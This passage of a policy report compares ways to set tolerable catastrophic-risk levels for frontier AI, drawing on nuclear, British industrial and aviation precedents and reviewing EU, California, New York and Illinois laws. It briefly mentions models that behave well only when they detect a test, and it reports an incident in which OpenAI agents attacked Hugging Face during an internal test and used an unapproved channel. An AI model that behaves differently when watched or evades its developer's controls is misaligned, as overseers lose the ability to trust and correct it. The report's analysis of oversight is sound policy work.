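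The best argument for keeping the framework flexible is that NIST can publish better guidance without waiting for Congress and correct it as evidence improves. A fixed number written into law today might be wrong by a factor of a hundred and would be harder to change. Barrett and colleagues therefore require that their advice not impose unreasonable costs or hold back useful innovation, and that it fit the enterprise risk management businesses already practice. They also expect voluntary guidance to gain some force over time, as insurers and courts come to treat it as part of due care.

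A flexible framework works less well as the price of safety rises. In the first example, the $1 million safeguard would save the company only $100,000 of its own losses, so buying it would cost a net $900,000 a year. A large company could easily afford that, and its directors might be embarrassed to refuse. But in the earlier example of the $200 billion developer, a safeguard that prevented $50 billion in expected harm saved the developer only $2 billion. If that safeguard cost $20 billion, a developer that fully counted the public's losses would have to give up $18 billion, while a rival that ignored them would keep it. Voluntarily counting the public's losses is therefore least likely to change decisions about the most expensive safeguards, which may be the ones that matter most for a catastrophe.

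*Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, a Tech Policy Press article by the team behind the Berkeley guide, argues that voluntary use is not enough. It calls for standards that include criteria for unacceptable risk, and wants governments to make them mandatory for developers of general-purpose models and give regulators the authority and resources to enforce them. It presents the guide as a contribution to developing those standards.

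## Could a public body set the tolerable level of risk instead?

An organization that counts harm to society measures risk differently, but it still decides how much risk to accept. In several older industries, a public body makes that decision. Safety engineers in those industries use the concept of "tolerable risk", which ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of technical standards, bases on the current values of society, whereas NIST starts from the organization's objectives. Regulators have set limits on society's behalf for nuclear power stations, British industrial sites and airliners, though some limits are more binding than others.

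### Nuclear power stations

The predecessor of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, judged safety without estimating risk. Engineers imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required several layers of protection. According to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until 1975.

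After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC's advisory committee of reactor experts urged it to consider numerical goals, and drafted a trial set the next year. The agency held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, and published a proposal for comment in 1982. It then tried out a revised version for two years and adopted the final goals in August 1986.

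The goals are that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and that its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity. Two numerical limits accompany these goals. For people within a mile of a plant, the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of dying in other accidents. If 1 person in 2,000 died in other accidents each year, for example, this limit would be 1 in 2 million a year. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

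The NRC reasoned that people living or working near a plant would have no special cause for concern about an addition of that size. Many industry commenters had wanted 1%.

Deaths among neighbors depend partly on the site, so the NRC also set benchmarks for events at the plant. A large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation, and severe core damage less than once in 10,000 years. The advisory committee wanted each level of these goals to be simpler than the level above it and consistent with it. The core-damage benchmark applies to each reactor, so 100 reactors that only just met it would together have severe core damage about once a century on average.

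The NRC uses the numerical goals to judge whether its regulations are strict enough, and individual plants do not have to meet them. A plant operator shows that its plant is safe by complying with the regulations. The 1986 policy was not a regulation, but it influenced how the agency decides whether to require changes at existing plants. In 1990 the commissioners wrote that risk estimates were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

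The agency also left sabotage out of the 1983 version of the goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. This gap matters for AI, since one of the main fears is that someone will deliberately use a model to kill people.

### Industrial hazards in Britain

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, divides risks into three regions. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives these guidelines for a person's yearly risk of death:

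- A risk above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in special cases.
- A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually require more safeguards unless they are reasonably practicable.
- A risk between these levels is tolerable if the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle known as ALARP.

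Under ALARP, an operator may typically refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries stay well below them. Much of the risk reduction therefore comes from the duty to keep buying reasonable safeguards. With a cap alone, a developer already below it would have little financial reason to buy safeguards that mostly protect outsiders. ALARP would require the developer to buy any whose cost was not grossly disproportionate.

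HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This limit comes from a political decision about the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Officials studied the installations, the reports came before Parliament, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. An official advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous materials.

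Operators of major hazard sites must show that they have identified every major accident hazard and taken all necessary measures to prevent accidents and limit their consequences. HSE assessors then examine the operators' predictions of what could go wrong. HSE says that its numbers are guidelines, not "rigid benchmarks", and that the 50-death criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations.

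### Airliners

The aviation limit is the strictest of the three and the most directly tied to a design. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in guidance from 1988, set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour on the probability of failures that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely.

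By the usual account, regulators derived this number from the accident record. Airliners had been suffering about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one such accident per 10 million flight-hours for all system failures together. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour. Before an aircraft enters service, its manufacturer shows compliance by giving the regulator an analysis of how components could fail, alone or in combination.

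Regulators had a long accident record to start from, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. But they also used a round guess of 100 failures, and the limit they set has still been a workable engineering target. A public body would similarly need to divide a limit for the whole AI industry into limits for each developer.

### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler and two co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI drew on these industries to propose how public bodies and companies could limit the risk from frontier models. They want companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model, because capabilities are easier to test.

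Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the risk thresholds, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when an activity may harm outsiders. A regulator doesn't profit from a release, so it has no financial reason to accept a 5% chance of catastrophe where the public would accept 0.6%. They add that companies have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable once they have seen the estimate. A limit that someone else set beforehand makes this harder, and it also leaves companies free to find the cheapest safeguards that work.

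Before choosing a number, a regulator has to decide which risks the limit will cover. For rocket launches, the FAA once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same. Similarly, a limit on biological attacks alone would have to be stricter than a limit on all AI catastrophes, because it would cover only part of the total risk. The regulator also has to choose a period. A yearly limit fits a company's planning, but a terrorist group might take several years to build a weapon with a model's help.

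The hardest choice is the baseline against which to measure risk. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the risk that AI adds. But if each developer may count its rivals' models as part of the existing danger, each can justify a reckless release by pointing to the others. OpenAI's clause about rivals' high-risk releases raises the same problem. A regulator could avoid it by measuring against a world without frontier models, though that comparison becomes harder to make each year.

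Regulators have set the tolerable level of risk by looking at risks people already accept, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits. Copying is the most common method, and many regulators use the same limit of 1 in a million a year for an individual's risk of death. Copying has drawbacks because hazards differ and people accept some more readily than others, as a guide to nuclear risk from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation explains. Shipping regulators tried a cost-benefit analysis and measured the benefits by company revenue. This would undervalue AI if many of its benefits, such as basic scientific discoveries, never became revenue.

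### From a limit for society to a test for one model

Suppose that a public body wants to limit the danger that someone will use an AI model to make a biological weapon. All the figures are invented, and every step contains an assumption that the body would have to defend:

1. All frontier models together may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills more than 10,000 people. This is a judgment about values.
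2. The body divides the limit equally among ten developers, so each may add 1 in 100,000. It assumes that the risks add up and that no new developer will appear.
3. Estimates could be too low by a factor of ten, so each developer's estimated risk must stay below 1 in 1,000,000.
4. There is a 1 in 10 chance each year that a group with the intent and materials, but not the skills, will try to make such a weapon with a given developer's model.
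5. One successful attack in ten would kill more than 10,000 people.
6. The developer's safeguards prevent 99% of such groups from getting useful help.

Let *x* be the probability that a group succeeds because of the model's help. The developer stays within its limit if

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × *x* ≤ 1/1,000,000, which means *x* ≤ 1%.

Nobody can test *x* directly, but Koessler and colleagues mention breaking a biological attack into five stages, from the idea to the release, and estimating each separately. Suppose testers could measure how often novices pass each stage using the model without its safeguards. Assume also that the five stages are equally hard, that passing one doesn't change the chance of passing the next, and that novices almost never pass all five without AI. If *r* is the success rate at each stage, then *r*^5 must be at most 1%, so the capability threshold is an *r* of about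 40%. If the model exceeds it, the developer needs better safeguards before release.

| Share of groups the safeguards stop | Highest success rate allowed at each stage |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| 90% | 25% |
| 99% | 40% |
| 99.9% | 63% |

The result resembles the capability levels in a frontier safety framework, but outsiders can trace it to a public limit and challenge any step in the derivation. Wrong guesses also change it less than one might expect. If the chance of an attempt were ten times higher than assumed, the threshold would fall only from 40% to 25%.

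If the true success rate at each stage is 50% when the tests show 40%, the risk is about three times higher than the developer thinks. The assumption that the stages are independent matters most. If one skill decided all five, so that anyone who passed one stage passed them all, the threshold would be 1% instead of 40%.

Because of such weaknesses, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company could keep a capability threshold even if the estimated risk were too high, provided it had good reason to distrust the estimate or the benefits were large. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it gives part of the choice back to the developer. To limit this, Koessler and colleagues suggest measures such as requiring the company to notify the regulator when it crosses a risk threshold, and possibly letting the regulator veto its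 decision.

### Who has to prove that a model is safe?

When evidence is poor, who bears the burden of proof can matter more than the exact risk limit. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose in *Affirmative safety* that a regulator should choose categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, and that developers should have to present evidence that they stay below those levels. Their illustrative limit is 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, major harm from cyberattacks and widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They give no time period, which matters because a company that released ten models a year would be allowed ten times as much risk under a per-model limit as under the same limit per year.

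NIST doesn't say what a developer should do if it can't measure the chance of catastrophe. Under affirmative safety, the developer may not proceed, which gives it a reason to investigate. In the earlier example, the developer had no financial reason to pay for a test that would show whether the probability of catastrophe was 0.01% or 4%. If it had to prove that the probability was below 0.6%, it would have to run the test or give up its $10 billion gain.

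Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about a model's behavior, its internal workings and how the developer trained it. They would also consider how well the company protects its models from theft, whether its staff take safety seriously, and whether it could respond to an emergency. Good behavior alone is weak evidence, because a model might behave well only when it detects a test. To check whether a developer could detect this, testers could train some models to always follow instructions and others to follow them only when monitored. The developer would have to tell them apart by their internal workings, on inputs where their outputs were identical. Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case.

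Affirmative safety could therefore stop frontier development until the science improved, if regulators applied it strictly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom Wasil and colleagues cite, put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe from AI at about 10–25% in 2023. That estimate covers the whole technology, not one company's models, but a developer whose chief executive believes anything close to it would struggle to prove a risk as low as 1 in 100,000. Supporters of the proposal would see this as a good reason to wait, while critics would see the requirement as a de facto ban.

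Wasil and colleagues also cite nuclear power as a precedent in which plants must stay below numerical limits. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because the NRC used its numbers mainly to judge its own regulations and declined to make them licensing standards. Britain's requirement that sites demonstrate they have taken all necessary measures is a closer match.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at UC Berkeley also recommend affirmative safety, but with thresholds that are easier to apply. They held a roundtable and a workshop with people from companies, governments, universities and civil society. They advise regulators and developers to compare a model with an appropriate base case, separate "minimal" from "substantial" increases in risk, and leave a margin of safety for errors. Where a number would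 be unreliable, they would add a qualitative judgment of the impact. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety, so that a lack of data isn't a reason to set no limit.

Raman and colleagues define intolerable risk much more broadly than catastrophe, including severe harm to human rights, inequality, economic loss and an "unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". They argue that a narrow focus on weapons would neglect damage that builds up slowly, such as discrimination by widely used systems. But it's hard to say what probability of an unwelcome change in values is acceptable, or who should decide that it is unwelcome. A public body would find it easier to begin with mass deaths, which people can count and nearly everyone wants to avoid.

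The 27 countries that agreed in Seoul to work on shared thresholds planned to define them before the February 2025 AI summit in Paris. That summit does not appear to have produced any agreed numerical limits.

### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

The most serious objection to an external limit is that nobody can tell whether a developer complies with it. Even in nuclear power, with decades of operating experience, risk estimates for similar plants have differed widely. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group that criticizes the industry's safety record, points to Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely than Sequoyah to have an accident, and later revised the figure to twice as likely. The true risks probably never differed by a factor of 13.

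Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates for frontier AI are worse still. Analysts have few past incidents to learn from and poorly understand why models fail. Relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weaknesses in infrastructure. A strict limit would then reward companies for producing low estimates. To counter this, Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies use outside assessors and have different people estimate different stages of a scenario, so that no one person can easily steer the overall estimate. Regulators might still have to make their own estimates, which would take money and expertise.

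The advisory committee behind the nuclear goals answered this objection in 1979. It acknowledged that engineering judgment would often be the main basis for a decision, but thought numerical goals would give that judgment a yardstick. But the NRC already had binding rules for the design and operation of reactors, and the goals helped it check them. A risk limit for AI would have far fewer established rules behind it. Capability thresholds with required safeguards could become those rules. A regulator would then enforce the thresholds and use the risk limit to decide whether they were strict enough. That would suit the current evidence better than asking each company to prove that the probability of a catastrophe is tiny.

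### Would a regulator choose better than a company?

A public body has incentives of its own. Officials may depend on the industry for information and future jobs, and a government that wants its companies to win an international race may accept more risk to help them. Before 2008, bank supervisors trusted the banks' own judgment too much. But the NRC kept its 0.1% limit when many in the industry asked for 1%.

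Regulators can also be slow. The NRC took seven years to go from the recommendation to the final goals, and then struggled to define a "large release" in practical terms. Frontier developers release several models a year. But a limit on deaths need not change whenever the technology does. The tests and capability thresholds would go out of date quickly, and a regulator could update those without reconsidering the limit.

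A public body could also be too cautious. Officials take the blame for disasters they allow, but few people notice the benefits of a product they block. Koessler and colleagues note that critics call the ALARP principle vague and say it leads to harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. In the example of the $200 billion developer, suppose that a regulator set the limit at 0.1% when 0.6% was right. It would wrongly block some releases, each worth up to $25 billion to everyone combined. That mistake is much cheaper than the developer's own limit of 5%, which would wrongly allow some releases that each cost everyone combined up to $220 billion on average.

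The comparison reverses if the benefits are large enough. If the model brought the public $240 billion instead of $20 billion, the developer's 5% limit would be right, and the cautious regulator would block releases worth up to $245 billion. The case for an external limit is therefore strongest when the possible harm is enormous and the benefits would still arrive after a delay.

### Can one number settle a dispute about values?

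Public bodies in rich countries have chosen very different limits for similar numbers of deaths. The table combines figures that Koessler and colleagues collected with a scaled version of HSE's 50-death criterion. The scaling keeps the average number of deaths per year the same.

| Rule | Allowed yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| HSE's criterion for industrial sites, scaled up | 1 in 100,000 |
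| British limits for transporting dangerous substances | Acceptable at 1 in 1 million, unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 |
| Dutch limit for nuclear plants | 1 in 1 billion |
| Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels | Acceptable at 1 in 100 billion, unacceptable at 1 in 1 billion |

Part of the difference comes from how much worse each regulator thinks it is for people to die in one accident rather than in separate ones. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely under the Dutch rule but only ten times less likely under the scaled British rule, so the gap between the rules widens with the size of the disaster. For an accident that killed a million people, the scaled British rule would allow a yearly probability of 1 in 100 million, and the Dutch rule would allow 1 in 1 quadrillion. Better risk estimates would not settle which rule is right. The invented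 limit in the biological weapons example, 1 in 10,000 for more than 10,000 deaths, is 100 times looser than the scaled British rule.

Some people reject the idea of a tolerable level of risk. HSE recognizes that society may regard certain consequences as too extreme to accept, however unlikely they are. Someone who feels this way about human extinction will not accept any risk of it above zero. Others think that large benefits can justify almost any small risk. HSE writes that its own boundaries result from negotiation and reflect the "value preferences of stakeholders", and that what is tolerable may differ between peace and war.

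This objection applies at least as strongly to the present arrangement. As Koessler and colleagues point out, companies already choose an acceptable level of risk every time they release a model. They usually don't state what level they chose. A public number lets people see what they disagree about and vote on it, even though it doesn't end the disagreement. Parliament could discuss the danger at Canvey Island because officials had put it into a report.

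### What about developers in other countries?

A national limit would not cover every developer whose models could harm that nation's people. In the earlier example, ten developers each run a 1% yearly risk of causing a catastrophe. If one country regulated six of them and cut their risk to 0.1% each, the combined yearly risk would fall from 9.6% to about 4.5%. Reaching a target of 1% would require the other four to reduce their risk too.

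Strict limits could also move development abroad. In the example, more than five new developers, each with a 1% risk, would have to start up elsewhere before the total returned to its old level. That seems unlikely if the same customers and investors are already backing the existing companies. But the calculation assumes that foreign developers would not take more risk. If they overtook the regulated companies and cut spending on safety, the limit would achieve less. A country can also apply its limit to any model sold on its market, wherever the developer is based, but this would not stop a foreign company from training a dangerous model or releasing it elsewhere.

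### Could a weak limit make AI less safe?

A limit can reduce safety if it applies to the wrong companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show this with a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. One company builds a general-purpose AI system and chooses how much to invest in its performance and its safety. A specialist, such as a company that sells to hospitals, then adapts the system and may further improve its performance and safety. The two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

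Suppose that, without regulation, the general-purpose developer brings safety to 6 on some scale and the specialist raises it to 10. The regulator then requires specialists to reach at least 9. Since the specialist must now reach 9 anyway, the developer can save money by stopping at 4. The specialist pays to raise safety from 4 to 9 and stops there, so the product ends up less safe than it would have been without the rule. These figures are invented, but Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak limits have this effect whenever costs follow a quadratic formula and both companies would have invested in safety and performance without regulation.

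In their model, the effect appears only when the required level is no higher than what the companies would have reached without regulation, and it never appears when the regulator targets only the general-purpose developer. Strong enough limits on both companies can leave both better off, because each can invest in safety without fearing that the other will do less.

The finding is a reason to avoid limits that apply only to the businesses that use frontier models, such as power companies or hospitals. Those businesses may be the easiest to regulate, because many already have a regulator, but they can do little about a dangerous capability that the developer built into the model. The finding comes from a theoretical model, however, which reduces safety to a single score that helps determine revenue. A frontier developer's safeguards against mass harm may bring in little revenue, so the developer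 may have invested little in them, and a limit on its customers would then have less investment to undermine. Even so, such a limit would do little to prevent a catastrophe that started inside the developer's own laboratory, before any customer had the model.

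## What duties to the public does the law impose on developers?

None of the main AI laws in the European Union or the United States sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Most of them require the largest developers to write, publish and follow safety rules, but let each developer decide what its rules are. These requirements go further than the promises companies made in Seoul, because authorities can now fine a developer that breaks its own rules.

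The table compares whose harm each law covers, who sets the tolerable level of risk, who checks, and the consequences of a breach. SB and AB stand for Senate Bill and Assembly Bill. The last row describes a California bill that never became law.

| Law | Harm it covers | Who sets the tolerable level | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Serious effects on the EU market, health, safety, rights or society as a whole | The developer, subject to review by the EU's AI Office | AI Office, often with outside evaluators | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of the model |
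| California SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The developer | Attorney General | Penalty of up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | The developer | A new state office and the Attorney General | Penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | The developer | An independent auditor every year, from 2028 | Penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
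| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Whatever risks the verifier assesses | Nobody | A state-approved verifier, if the developer hires one | The verifier or auditor can lose its status |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Ultimately a court, under a standard of reasonable care | An independent auditor every year | Penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then up to 30% |

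### Europe's rules for the largest models

The EU AI Act imposes separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. Because the definition covers harm to the public, a developer cannot leave out that harm on the grounds that others would bear it. But the definition sets no numerical threshold for deaths or damage.

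The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, to assess and mitigate systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the model from theft. The article doesn't specify how far the developer must reduce the risk.

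The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote at the Commission's invitation and published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show another way that it meets them.

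The safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer defines tiers, mainly by what the model can do, and explains which tiers it considers acceptable and why. It must leave a safety margin for errors, and it may continue with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable. In many cases it must also use independent evaluators. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

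Under the Code, unlike the NIST framework, a developer that exceeds its own limit must stop until it has reduced the risk, and a public body reads the developer's reasons for choosing that limit. The Act gives the AI Office no figure for judging whether the limit is too lax, but the office is not bound by the developer's opinion, because the duty to mitigate systemic risk comes from the Act. A company can follow its own criteria and still fail to meet that duty.

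The duties took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and ask for access to the source code. If an evaluation gives it "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies that ignore these requests risk a fine.

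The power to withdraw a model probably matters more than the fine. Suppose the $200 billion developer in the earlier example had a yearly turnover of $40 billion, making the largest possible fine $1.2 billion. Even if that fine were certain, it would cut the developer's $10 billion gain from an unlawful release to $8.8 billion. The highest probability of catastrophe the developer would accept would fall from 5% to 4.4%, still far above the public's limit of 0.6%. But if the Commission withdrew the model soon after release, the developer would lose most of the European part of its gain.

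The Act applies mainly to models that a company places on the EU market. A model that a developer only tests or uses internally may fall outside it, depending on the use. This gap is significant because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal test.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

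SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Damage that builds up over many small incidents does not count. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage, although a bank would rank a collapse in its own share price among its top risks.

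SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish, and comply with, a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, and the risks of using its models internally. The law therefore makes the company's promises enforceable, but it doesn't set the thresholds.

Holding developers to their own promises can penalize the more careful company. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model if the estimated probability of catastrophe is above 5%, and another sets its limit at 0.1%. The first can lawfully release a model at 4%, while the second breaks the law if it releases one at 0.2%, a twentieth of the risk. A cautious lawyer would advise both companies to promise less. Publishing the promises is the main counterweight, since journalists, customers and legislators can see which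 company made the weaker one.

Developers can also change their frameworks, but if the change is material, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. xAI didn't have to explain why it dropped its capability thresholds in 2025. Today it would have to give a reason, but the law doesn't require a good one.

The legislature wrote in its opening statement of intent that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. That phrase does not appear in any of the enforceable duties.

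Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. If a penalty of that size were certain, it would lower the limit of the developer in the example from 5% to 4.9995%. SB 53 gives the Attorney General no power to block a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, adds that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

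The duty to protect whistleblowers may be the most useful of these. SB 53 protects employees who work on severe risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if their company has broken no rule. An employee who thinks a lawful 5% threshold is reckless can therefore report this to the Attorney General. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

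Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. It would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. OpenAI's agents did use an unapproved channel, so a lawyer could argue either way.

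### The release ban that New York dropped

New York came closer to forbidding dangerous releases. An early version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, Senate bill S6953-A, would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Like the laws that passed, this version set no numerical limit on risk. But a court could have found a release unreasonably risky even if the developer had followed its own rules.

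The same version required yearly independent audits and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also let courts look past a corporate structure set up to avoid liability, which would have made it harder for a company to protect itself by putting a dangerous project into a subsidiary with few assets.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. In March 2026 she signed the replacement, which closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final act omits the third-party audit and whistleblower protections and lowers the fines.

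The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not ban releases that create unreasonable risk, so a developer could, without breaking the law, release a model that its own framework wrongly treats as safe. The act does forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying its share of the office's costs and filing a disclosure statement that lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts.

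New York's RAISE Act is stricter than California's law in some ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework, and must report incidents within 72 hours. The act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A bill from Senator Andrew Gounardes, who also sponsored RAISE, would direct that office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill has been in committee since May, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). It would restore part of what the amendment to RAISE removed, but a regulator rather than a court would first decide what is unreasonable.

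### Auditors in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It repeats most of the duties and definitions in California's law and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party from January 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as the main difference from the laws of California and New York, which don't require one.

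The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a redacted report and a summary within 30 days, and must send the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and penalties rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

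The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, which includes complying with its own framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether the thresholds are strict enough. The audit makes it harder for a developer to hide violations of its framework, such as skipping a promised test, but the auditor can do little about a test the developer never promised.

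The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. Their support is some evidence that the largest developers do not expect audits to cost them much. It also fits the argument about races, since a careful company has reason to want its rivals to face the same checks.

### Who defines "safe" for California's verifiers?

California passed two more laws about auditors in September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria and procedures by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations," which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors who carry out the audits it covers must register and avoid conflicts of interest, and the state can remove those who break the rules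 and refer them to the Attorney General.

SB 813 doesn't define an acceptable outcome. Under the enacted text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant seeking approval as a verifier proposes its own "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies". The agency judges whether the applicant is competent and independent, and consults working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. Two approved verifiers could therefore test the same model against different standards and reach different conclusions. No developer has to hire a verifier, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". If someone later sues over harm from a model, an audit under an identified standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

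Earlier versions of the bill gave the state more say over the outcome. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes one in which the Attorney General would have approved a private certifier only if its plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". The bill did not define "acceptable", so the certifier would have proposed a definition for the Attorney General to accept or reject. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. A later version would have set up a state commission to write minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

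Dropping the presumption was probably good for the public, because a developer could have chosen the most lenient certifier and used its certificate as a defense after a catastrophe. But the final law also dropped the state's judgment of the outcome, so the verifier and its client decide what the audit should prove.

Money could also limit how independent such checks are. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for its models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but an investigator without the credits would have needed a large budget.

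### The duty of care that California rejected

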